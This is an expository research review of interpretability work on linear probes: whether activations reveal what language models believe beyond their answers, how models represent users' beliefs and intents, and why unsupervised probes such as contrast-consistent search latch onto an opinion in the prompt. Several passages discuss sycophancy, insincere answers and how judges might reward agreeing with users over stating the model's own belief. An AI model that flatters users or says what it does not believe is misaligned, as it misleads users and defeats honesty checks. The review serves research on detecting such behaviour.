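If a probe reads the model's belief, it should usually agree with the model's answer. But researchers have repeatedly found that probes are right more often than models' answers, and some have concluded that models "know" the truth but output something else.

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on two early base models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They compared the answer each model gave the higher probability with the answer a linear probe scored higher. On GPT-J, the probe was more accurate by 0.7 percentage points on questions from web searches, 4.5 on science exam questions and 20.6 on CREAK, a set of true and false claims.

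Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements by confidence. In most of them, either the probe or the output was unsure. Sometimes the model was confidently wrong while the probe gave a middling probability, so the probe's advantage came from better calibration. In other cases, each method did better on a different subset of the questions. CREAK was the only dataset where the probe was often confidently right while the output was confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors there. The output's accuracy on CREAK was 50.4%, no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the result.

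The comparison also favoured the probe, which was trained on many labelled examples while the model was given none. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct question-and-answer pairs, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 points on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 points on web searches.

Orgad and colleagues made the stronger claim again with newer models. They trained probes on activations at the tokens that spell out the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities. Using the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, mainly those where the model showed no preference for the right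 answer. But a probe trained on one dataset rarely did better than output probabilities on another.

The most careful case for hidden knowledge is that of Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and measured knowledge of a question q as

K(q) = (correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs)

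This measure is an AUROC within a single question. The answers can be scored by a probe or from the model's output, for example by the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. Ranking six candidate answers by output probability placed the correct answer above the incorrect one in 3 of 8 pairs. Asking the model to verify the answers got 5 pairs right, and the probe got all 8.

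On average, the probe beat the best output score by a relative 14% in Llama-3-8B, 48% in Mistral-7B, 57% in Gemma-2-9B and 12.5% in the larger Qwen3-32B. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in the test questions out of the probe's training data, so it could not have learned the answers there. But using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only slightly, to 23.7% from 22.3% with output probability. The probe had also been fitted to labelled examples, unlike any of the output scores.

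Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) originally reported much larger gaps in *Correctness Is a Direction*. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they computed a direction from 50 labelled questions and used it to choose among given answers. It beat output probability by up to 32.0 points on exam questions, and by 38.1 to 51.8 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. However, their baseline scored each answer by its probability as text, which can penalise a correct answer for being long or oddly worded. On TruthfulQA, likely text is also often false, and 50 examples may be enough to teach a probe what a debunking answer sounds like. The paper's October 2026 version is titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests the opposite conclusion.

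Studies that make fuller use of the output also find smaller gaps. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined several kinds of output information into one error detector. Adding activations to that detector raised its AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the gain was less than 0.005, but the detector was already close to perfect. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models, and that readouts of the output could not recover the rest.

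*Revealing economic facts* (2025) provides evidence on the other side. Linear models trained on a language model's activations, with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than its text output did, especially less common statistics. The result held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It may be specific to numbers, since a model could represent a rough magnitude without being able to produce an exact figure.

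The evidence therefore supports a weaker form of the claim that models know more than they say. Activations often carry some extra information about correctness, especially when the model is unsure. But when a model gets a neutral question wrong, there is little evidence that it usually holds the right answer with confidence.

### What a belief would have to do

A probe that follows the model's answers may not have found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

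A probe is accurate if its verdicts are mostly right on statements whose truth the model should know. Current probes do well on this test, but it is a weak test of belief because fact and belief coincide on those statements. Other properties coincide with them too, so a probe for "most Westerners believe this" would also pass on almost any set of statements that researchers can label with confidence.

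A probe's verdicts are coherent if they fit together, so that a claim and its negation get opposite verdicts. Probes trained only on plain statements often aren't coherent. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of logistic probes, when two models' probes both accepted a false claim about a simple fact, both also accepted its true opposite 98% of the time. Training the probes on both claims in each pair reduced this to 48%. But coherence may then partly reflect how the researchers trained the probe, and many things other than beliefs are coherent, including the set of claims that most Westerners accept.

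Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across topics, and current probes do badly at this. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transfer poorly, and Armstrong and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA in two small models. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a partly practical requirement. A model might track truth differently for different topics, but researchers could not then use a probe trained on one topic to read the model's beliefs about another.

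A model uses a representation if it relies on it to decide what to output. Steering can change whether a model answers TRUE or FALSE, which is evidence of use in a narrow task. In wider tasks it is hard to know what evidence to look for, because a deceptive model would need accurate beliefs as much as an honest one.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid, a task where the best move is known. Before the model reasoned about its move, probes decoded with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and they decoded its location to within one cell 95.5% of the time. Even so, the model's moves often matched this information poorly. After reasoning, its moves matched better, although its location had become harder to decode. Changing the activations during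 reasoning gave only limited control over the move.

By these standards, truth probes detect something like belief on familiar facts, but they are not yet a general way to read what a model believes.

### Honesty and the limits of training

Whether a model's answer is honest depends on what the model believes. If a model believes that Australia's capital is Sydney and says so, it is honest but mistaken. If it says Canberra only because the user did, while still believing the answer is Sydney, it is being insincere even though the answer is correct. A lie detector that checked only the facts would misclassify both answers.

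Training has a related limit. Judges can reward a correct answer that a model does not believe, and the model may memorise it. But Kazei points out that a model does not necessarily represent whether an answer is correct. If nothing in its activations distinguishes the true answer, the model cannot learn a general rule of giving true answers, and the closest rule it can learn is to say what it believes.

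A model may not always earn the most reward by stating its own belief, even if the judges make no mistakes. Suppose a model's beliefs are right on 70% of hard questions, and users who offer an opinion on them are right 75% of the time. Judges who reward only correct answers would then reward the model more often for agreeing with the user than for stating its own belief.

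## How easily other people's beliefs, including the user's, can be read

A model that corrects a user's mistake has to represent the user's answer separately from its own. Most research on how models represent other people's beliefs uses characters in stories instead of users. The stories follow the design of psychology tests of whether a child understands that someone else can believe something false.

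### What a story character believes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model, short stories in which something changes and the main character either notices or doesn't. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. A statement about what is in the pitcher follows the story.

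Each combination of story and statement has two labels. The "oracle" label records whether the statement is true in the story, and the "protagonist" label records whether Noor believes it.

| Noor | Statement: the pitcher contains | Oracle label: true in the story | Protagonist label: Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| sees the swap | almond milk | yes | yes |
| sees the swap | oat milk | no | no |
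| misses the swap | almond milk | yes | no |
| misses the swap | oat milk | no | yes |

Zhu and colleagues read the activations of attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Mistral-7B has 1,024 of them. For every head, they trained one logistic regression probe per label on the activation at the final token.

The facts of the story (the oracle label) could be decoded accurately from many heads, in every part of the network except the earliest layers. The character's belief (the protagonist label) was also linearly decodable, but from far fewer heads. Most heads were at chance, but a group in the middle layers scored above 80%.

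They then tested whether these heads affect the model's answers by steering the heads with the best probes, scaling each push to how much that head's activations normally vary along the chosen direction. The model answered two-option questions about what the character believes. A pair of stories counted as correct only if the model answered both versions correctly, because a model that always answers from the facts gets every "sees" version right without tracking beliefs.

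| Direction added in Mistral-7B | Character sees the event | Character misses it | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Away from "this is true" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Towards "the character believes this and it is false" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Pushing along the direction for the character's belief had no useful effect by itself. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal for the facts overpowered it. Pushing against that signal improved results, which fits their explanation. A probe trained on all four combinations of the two labels gave the most effective direction, which nearly doubled the score.

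The result did not carry over well to a second model, DeepSeek-7B, where the same kind of direction raised accuracy from 0.47 to 0.74 when the character missed the event but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.63 when she saw it. The score for getting both right barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.38. This looks more like a shift towards one kind of answer than better tracking of beliefs.

### Why the character's belief is harder to read

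The protagonist label is the same as the oracle label if the character saw the event, and the opposite if the character missed it. Let f be the oracle label, which is 1 if the statement is true in the story and −1 if it is false. Let s be 1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if she missed it. Noor believes the statement exactly when f × s = 1.

Now suppose a head carries f along one direction and s along another, and a linear probe computes the score

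a f + d s + c

with any weights a and d and any constant c. For the two rows of the table in which Noor believes the statement, the scores are a + d + c and −a − d + c, which average c. For the two rows in which she doesn't, they are −a + d + c and a − d + c, which also average c. No choice of weights can therefore put both of the first pair above both of the second. Logistic regression on equal numbers of the four cases sets a and d to zero and ends up guessing.As with the match between a response and a user's opinion, a probe can only succeed if the model has already combined the two pieces of information. The heads that scored above 80% show that Mistral-7B does this to some extent, but heads that carry only the separate pieces would look just like the majority, which were at chance.

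A probe needs much less information to predict the oracle label. The coworker swaps the milk in both versions, so "almond" is always true and the probe can ignore whether Noor was looking. This favours the facts in the comparison, since the story states them and the model has to work out the belief. When a user writes "I think Sydney is the capital", the prompt states the belief and the model has to know the fact. The finding that facts are easier to read than a character's beliefs is therefore no reason to expect the truth to be easier to read than a user's stated opinion. It is more relevant to opinions that the model must infer.

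### Later studies of characters

A 2024 replication by Bortoletto and colleagues also found that what is true in the story became readable in the earliest layers, while what the character believes became readable only at intermediate depth, according to a summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). One would expect this order if the model computes the belief from the facts and from what the character saw.

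Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) report an apparently contrary result in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*. They probed LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes video as well as text, on clips of two characters moving between three rooms, where a closed door blocks a character's view. Probes accurately decoded the character's belief from many attention heads, in layers from the middle to the last.

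But their labels mean something different. Their positive examples have both the correct viewpoint and the correct inference about the character's belief, while the negative ones have a wrong viewpoint or a wrong inference. A head could separate some of these by detecting that a viewpoint doesn't fit the story, without representing what the character believes. Li and colleagues also think the grid world's simplicity helps the information reach the final layers. Either would explain why so many more heads succeeded than in Mistral-7B.

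Steering raised the share of story pairs that LLaVA-Next-Video got right in both versions from 0.8% to 22.0%, and raised Qwen2-VL's share from 23.6% to 31.2%. However, flipping a coin for each answer would get 25% of pairs right. Before steering, LLaVA-Next-Video almost always got at least one version wrong, and steering seems to have disrupted that pattern rather than taught the model to track beliefs.

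Steele and colleagues asked how a model keeps a belief apart from reality when the prompt gives both, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They looked for a small set of directions in the model's activations where copying in the values from a prompt about another colour would change the answer to that colour. The directions they found for Anna's belief also worked on questions about the real cup, retaining 89–95% of their effect. A separate set of directions, at the position where the model answers, determined whether it gave Anna's colour or the real one.

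In these models, then, "blue" and "this is what Anna thinks" are separate pieces of information, so a probe that detects the colour has not necessarily found a belief. In the Sydney example, a probe could detect that the city under discussion is Sydney without detecting that Sydney is the user's answer rather than the correct one. Steele and colleagues also found that the model looks up the value again when it reaches the question, so a probe on an earlier token might miss a belief that the model later uses.

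The researchers also compared stated beliefs with inferred ones. In the inferred version, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. Three models with 3 billion parameters could not reliably infer Carol's belief, but three with 7 billion could. Changing whom Carol saw changed the answer in 99% of cases, but it made almost no difference when the prompt stated her belief.

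The two kinds of belief nevertheless shared much of their representation. In base models, directions found with stated beliefs kept 74–97% of their effect when applied to inferred ones, and vice versa. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, directions from stated beliefs kept only 47% of their effect on inferred ones, though the reverse figure stayed at 89%. The tests used one-line stories about colours, built from a few templates, so they show what a model can do in a simple case. The results still suggest that a probe for stated beliefs may miss part of an inferred one, particularly in a chat model.

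A model can also represent what real people believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* describes a probe that separates claims people of a past era believed from claims that counted as false at the time. The probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the paper treats the two as distinct properties. If the same holds for a present-day user, a researcher could read the user's belief separately from the truth.

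### From characters to the user

Models acknowledge a character's false belief more reliably than a user's. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tested whether models would confirm that someone held a belief the prompt had just attributed to them. When the belief was false, models answered correctly 80.7% of the time if it belonged to "James" or "Mary" and 54.4% if the user stated it in the first person. For true beliefs, the gap was about three percentage points.

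A first-person belief is no harder to find in the prompt than James's, so the gap probably reflects the tendency to fact-check that Nguyen and Salim found. They also found that when the models failed to confirm the belief, they attended more to the claim itself. Suppressing this attention recovered some of the lost accuracy in at least one model.

Early research that looked inside models for information about users mostly studied demographics. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They built an interface that showed users these readings during a chat and let users change them.

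### Belief Self-Distillation

Training a probe for a user's traits requires labels, and the user's real age or income may be the wrong label because the model may have inferred something different. If a model mistakes a wealthy user for a poor one, its travel advice will reflect that mistake. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore took the labels from the model itself. Their method compresses what the model has inferred about a user into a short vector that researchers can read and edit.

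The researchers started with about 58,000 texts, roughly half real conversations between users and assistants and the rest adversarial prompts. For each text, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as income (low, middle or high) and education. They rotated the order of the options, used several wordings and averaged the results, because models tend to favour certain option letters. This gives a probability, written b, for each value of each attribute.

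The next step uses two frozen copies of the same model. One copy reads the conversation but not the question. A matrix A turns its activation h at the last token into a vector of 128 numbers, 32 times shorter than the original:

v = A h

The other copy reads the question, for example about the user's income, but never sees the conversation. A second matrix B adds the short vector to its activation h′:

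h′ + B v

The second copy then answers, with probabilities b̂. Training adjusts only A and B, to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between b and b̂, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 if they are identical. The second copy's only information about the conversation is v, so v has to contain whatever the model needs to give the same answers about the user.

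Holmov and colleagues trained linear probes on the vector v to predict the model's most probable answer for each attribute. They edited the vector by adding, through B, the difference between the average vectors for two values, such as middle and low income.

### Stated traits against inferred ones

Holmov and colleagues also trained probes the more usual way, on prompts that state a trait outright. They wrote cues for every value of every attribute and put them before ordinary tasks, which gave 15,000 prompts. They then tested both these probes and probes trained on natural conversations on each kind of text. The scores are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives rare values the same weight as common ones.

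| Probe trained on | Tested on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues | Explicit cues | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Explicit cues | Natural conversation | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Natural conversation | Natural conversation | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Natural conversation | Explicit cues | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

These probes read the full activation. Those on the 128-number vector scored slightly lower, at 0.66 to 0.68 on natural conversation.

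The probes trained on explicit cues were almost useless on natural conversation. Each attribute has two to six values, so random guessing would score up to about 0.34 on average. So a near-perfect score on prompts where a trait is stated explicitly is no evidence that a probe can detect what the model has inferred from an ordinary chat.

The drop from 0.99 to 0.43 has more than one cause, though, because both the text and the label change between the two tests. With explicit cues, the right answer is whatever the researchers wrote into the prompt. With natural conversation, it is the model's most probable answer about the user. If the model assigns similar probabilities to several answers about someone's income, the top one is close to arbitrary and no probe could predict it well. This may also partly explain why the probes trained on natural conversation reach only about 0.7.

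Stated traits are still much easier to read (0.98–0.99 against 0.70–0.72) when each probe is tested on the kind of text it was trained on, which is a fairer comparison.

Editing the vector changed the model's answers about the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, it switched 78% of answers to the target value. Holmov and colleagues switched 21% by steering the full activation with a push of the same size, and 13% with a random direction. The advantage over steering the full activation was smaller in the other models, at 23% for OLMo-3-7B and 13% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen's answers were also easily disturbed, as a random push switched 27% of them.

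The edits were not very precise. In Llama, an edit aimed at one attribute also changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve. The test also resembled the training, since Holmov and colleagues scored the edits with the same multiple-choice questions they had trained B to answer. They do give some examples outside that format, such as an edit that changed a film recommendation.

### Intent that the user leaves unsaid

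Probes sometimes still work when information is inferred rather than stated. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied whether people want recognition or criticism when they share something they have made. The user either states the wish ("I'd rather hear the flaws now") or gives a context that implies it ("it's a birthday present for my mom" or "it's going in my portfolio"). Every message ends in the same words, and the probe reads the activation just before the reply.

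| | Best probe accuracy in six models | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Inferred intent | 0.87–0.95 | 0.65 |

Classifiers based on word counts performed at chance on stated intent because Kwon tested every classifier on phrasings it had not seen in training. On these new phrasings, the probe's accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B rose from 0.74 at layer 6 to 1.00 at layer 24. When Kwon allowed the wording to give away the answer, accuracy was already 1.00 at layer 6. An early layer can therefore show that the user used certain words, but recognising the same wish in new words takes more computation.

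Inferred intent was slightly harder to read than stated intent. It was also easier to predict from the words alone, so less of the score can be credited to the model's own inference. The probes may also have partly detected warmth, since a present for one's mother is a warmer subject than a portfolio. Kwon checked this by training probes on warm messages and testing them on neutral ones. Their accuracy was 0.63 to 0.83, which is still some evidence for intent, but much weaker than the headline figures.

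A probe trained only on stated intent also got a perfect score on hand-written messages with no stated wish, such as "six months sober today, wanted to tell someone". This is the opposite of what Holmov and colleagues found, but Kwon's task was much easier. Kwon's probe had to distinguish two clearly different wishes in short messages written to express one or the other, while Holmov and colleagues' probe had to distinguish up to six values of a trait that a conversation may barely touch on.

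The models didn't always act on the user intent that the probes could decode. Three of the six gave users the recognition they wanted in only 57–65% of cases, and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Steering raised the rate to 85–98%.

### Reading what a model's behaviour implies

Holmov and colleagues asked a model about its user, but the answers may not reveal what the model acts on. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues from the research lab Transluce instead used the model's behaviour as the label. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, the model's "revealed belief" is that the user lives in Japan.

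They collected up to 109,000 examples covering 80 attributes, keeping only those in which the model's behaviour matched the intended value. They used the examples for 74 of the attributes to train a decoder, a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about the user in words. They kept the other six attributes, including gender, for testing.

On real conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief about the user's gender 73% of the time. It did better on this second measure than a linear probe, which is unsurprising because the probe was trained on users' actual gender rather than on the model's belief about it.

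The label was hard to obtain outside artificial prompts. When Choi and colleagues asked the models to write a story about the user, the main character was nearly always female, whatever the conversation had been about. They found only two questions that worked without a heavy bias, and those worked only for gender in the 8B model. Most real conversations contain only weak evidence of even a well-defined trait.

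A decoder that answers in words could also succeed by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and inferring the trait itself, since many of the training examples mention the trait in the prompt. The LessWrong post *current activation oracles are hard to use* raises this problem for a similar kind of decoder and reports worse performance on tasks designed to rule it out. One of those tasks was to detect when Qwen3-32B changes its answer because a hint reveals the user's preference, which is close to what a study of sycophancy would need a decoder to do. Linear probes are less exposed to this problem because they can't do any reasoning of their own.

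### Assumptions about what the user wants

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with agreement. The researchers asked language models to rate users from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, including whether the user is seeking validation, whether the user knows more about the situation than the model, and whether the user is right. They then trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations of two Llama models, averaged over the whole prompt.

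Averaged over the dimensions, the probes explained 64% of the variance in the ratings on the 70B model and 50% on the 8B model. Seeking emotional support was the easiest dimension to read (91% and 77%). Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the probes could separate high ratings from low ones within each source of prompts, so that the style of a dataset could not help. The average AUROC was 0.81–0.85 for the 70B model and 0.72–0.81 for the 8B model.

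Cheng and colleagues used ratings from GPT-4o and Gemini as well as Llama. Llama's activations predict the ratings from other companies' models, which suggests that the probes partly detect properties of the message, such as distress, that any capable reader would notice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the directions may reflect the language of the prompt. But when they added an instruction such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support", or its opposite, nearly all the probes' scores changed as expected. Steering along these directions changed how much the model flattered or reassured people, but had weak and inconsistent effects on factual questions.

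### Preferences that a model must learn to infer

The studies so far found information about users in models that weren't specially trained to infer it, but for some kinds of inference, such models lack that information. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* gave Gemma-2-9B five rounds of choices between three flights and showed it which flight a simulated user picked in each round. The user had fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, but never stated them.

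From these choices, one can calculate how probable each possible set of preferences is. The researchers trained linear probes to predict these ideal probabilities from the model's activations. They found almost no trace of them in the original model. After fine-tuning on an ideal reasoner's recommendations, the probabilities could be read from the middle layers, with a divergence of 0.25 after four rounds (0 would be a perfect match). Fine-tuning on the flights the user really preferred also worked, but less well, with a divergence of 0.40.

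How easily a probe can read an inferred preference depends on whether inferring it helped the model during training. This complicates explanations in which a feature affects behaviour because it is easy to read. If judges reward agreement, a model may learn to infer users' opinions because of that reward, and a probe would then find them easy to read. To show that these opinions were already easy to read, a researcher would have to test the model before preference training begins.

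### The missing comparison

Almost none of this research decodes what a user believes about a disputed fact. The 13 attributes that Holmov and colleagues studied include political orientation and whether a user is seeking the truth or confirmation, but not any particular opinion. Choi and colleagues say their method could look for knowledge of a specific fact, but they tested it on traits such as gender, country and religion. Kwon decoded what people want from a reply, and the flight study decoded tastes, which can't be true or false.

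The "user is right" rating of Cheng and colleagues combines the user's opinion with the truth, so it is only an apparent exception. A user who thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney should get a low rating, and one who thinks it is Canberra should get a high one. A user who correctly says that Paris is the capital of France should also get a high rating. A probe for this rating would detect whether the model represents the user as mistaken, but not what the user believes.

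The stories of Zhu and colleagues suit this test because they contain true and false beliefs in equal numbers and label the belief and the fact separately. A version for users would take facts that the model has to know rather than read, and give users right and wrong opinions about them, some stated and some only implied. Probes for the opinion and for the fact could then use the same activations. Given the near-perfect scores on explicit cues, stated opinions would likely be at least as easy to read as the truth. For implied opinions, such as a user's view of Australia's capital, I would not extrapolate from the scores of 0.7 on traits or 0.9 on intent. The character studies suggest that the fact could well be easier to read in those cases.

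## When an opinion in the prompt hides the answer from label-free probes

The closest evidence to the missing comparison comes from prompts that contain both a question and someone's opinion about the answer. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) trained probes on such prompts without labels. Nothing in the training specified whether to detect the opinion or the answer, and the probes mostly detected the opinion.

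### Contrast-consistent search

They mainly targeted contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS avoids human labels, which may reflect people's mistakes, and relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to the same question.

CCS starts from contrast pairs, in which each question is written out with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two texts is true, but CCS has no information about which. Let x⁺ be the model's activation at the end of the "Yes" text and x⁻ the activation at the end of the "No" text. The most obvious difference between x⁺ and x⁻ comes from the last word, so a normalisation step subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every x⁺ and the average "No" activation from every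 x⁻.

A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ or p⁻. Training looks for the weights that minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The consistency loss is 0 when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

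To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result is above 0.5. The losses don't determine whether a high value means "yes" or "no", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the more accurate one.

Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would behave consistently under negation, and their first results were encouraging. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one option, and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS still scored 83.8% on that model, so it seemed able to find the right answer in the model's activations even when the prompt made the model's own answers less accurate.

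### Any yes-or-no feature can achieve a perfect loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the losses do not single out truth. Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, for example 1 if the question mentions Sydney and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its losses are

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0

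The second line holds because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss. Its answer to each question is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h, so it only detects whether the question mentions Sydney. In a second theorem, they showed that for any CCS probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is another probe with the same loss that sorts them that way.

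These theorems show that a probe can have a low loss without having found the truth. They don't show that training will find a probe that computes h, or even that a linear probe can compute h from a model's activations. The feature CCS finds in practice depends on the model and the prompt, so identifying it takes experiments.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. They compared CCS with two simpler label-free methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the differences x⁺ − x⁻ vary most, and k-means sorts the differences into two clusters. They ran every method with 50 random seeds. They used a probe with random weights as the floor and logistic regression with labels as the ceiling.

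In the first experiment, the label-free methods were meant to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They did this well on ordinary prompts with Chinchilla. The researchers then randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. PCA and k-means now sorted the prompts by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly.

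Next, they replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and said that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. After the review, the prompt included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random, and ended with "I think it is" and one of the two labels. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. CCS predicted the opinion more consistently than it had predicted the random words, and the result held at every layer of Chinchilla they tested.

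In the third experiment, the task was to choose which of two topics a text was about. The prompt began with three examples of Alice's answers but did not give her opinion on the text in question. She was always right in one version, while in the other she gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes in Chinchilla gave the wrong answer Alice would give, although they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate on both.

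Farquhar and colleagues call this opinion implicit, but the prompt says outright that Alice always answers wrongly about companies. The probed text also ends with "Alice says" and a choice. That sentence is true when the choice is the wrong answer she would give, so a probe that tracks her answers could still be detecting truth. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about opinions a model has to infer.

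On the Alignment Forum, Farquhar and colleagues describe an experiment that came closer to testing an inferred belief. They wrote statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and looked for CCS probes that had learned those beliefs. The probes were inconsistent and inaccurate, and they could not tell whether their hypothesis was wrong, Chinchilla was too weak or their code had a bug.

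### Why the opinion survives normalisation

Both texts in a pair contain the same opinion, so a probe that detected only "Alice thinks it is positive" would give them the same probability, and its consistency loss would be high. But the two texts differ in whether the last word matches Alice's opinion. If she thinks the review is positive, only the text ending in "positive" agrees with her. The Alignment Forum discussion confirms that the probes learned this kind of combination of opinion and last word.

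In these pairs, correctness also depends on a match, in this case between the last word and the review. A comment on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* makes the same point about truth. Because agreement with Alice and correctness are both relations, the experiment compares them fairly in one important respect.

A little algebra shows how one can hide the other. Let a be 1 if Alice thinks the review is positive and −1 if she thinks it is negative, and let s be the same for the review's real sentiment. Suppose the model represents agreement with Alice along a direction u and correctness along a direction v. Subtracting x⁻ from x⁺ cancels everything the two texts share, and normalisation has already removed the effect of the last word by itself. That leaves

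x⁺ − x⁻ = 2a u + 2s v

If u has length 3, v has length 1 and they are perpendicular, the differences have nine times as much variance along u as along v. PCA's top component will be u, which predicts Alice's opinion perfectly but the review's sentiment only half the time. A probe trained with labels could use v and classify every review correctly.

CCS also favours directions with high variance. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained it on Llama-2-7B with each of its losses removed in turn. On statements about which country a city is in, accuracy was 99% with both losses, 98% with only the confidence loss and 70% with only the consistency loss. They showed that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards the directions in which activations vary most. The logical property that motivated CCS seems to contribute little to its accuracy. Consistent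 with this, Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, even though PCA ignores negation.

The probe may be detecting a repeated word rather than a belief. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their results would look the same if it only detected whether the prompt used the same word for Alice's view and for the answer. A model could still use that signal to agree with people, but detecting a repeated word takes much less computation than judging a review.

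### Prominent is not the same as present

The opinion was the most prominent feature in these activations, but they still contained the right answer. In a plot of Chinchilla's activations, the prompts split into two groups by Alice's opinion, and each group split again by the sentiment of the review. Logistic regression with labels also still worked well, but Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on the training examples, so this is weaker evidence than it seems.

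*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiments on smaller models and kept 30% of the examples for testing. On Mistral-7B, with Alice's opinion in the prompt, logistic regression classified 85% of the reviews correctly and CCS 56%. A researcher who saw only the CCS score might have concluded that the model encoded little about the reviews' content.

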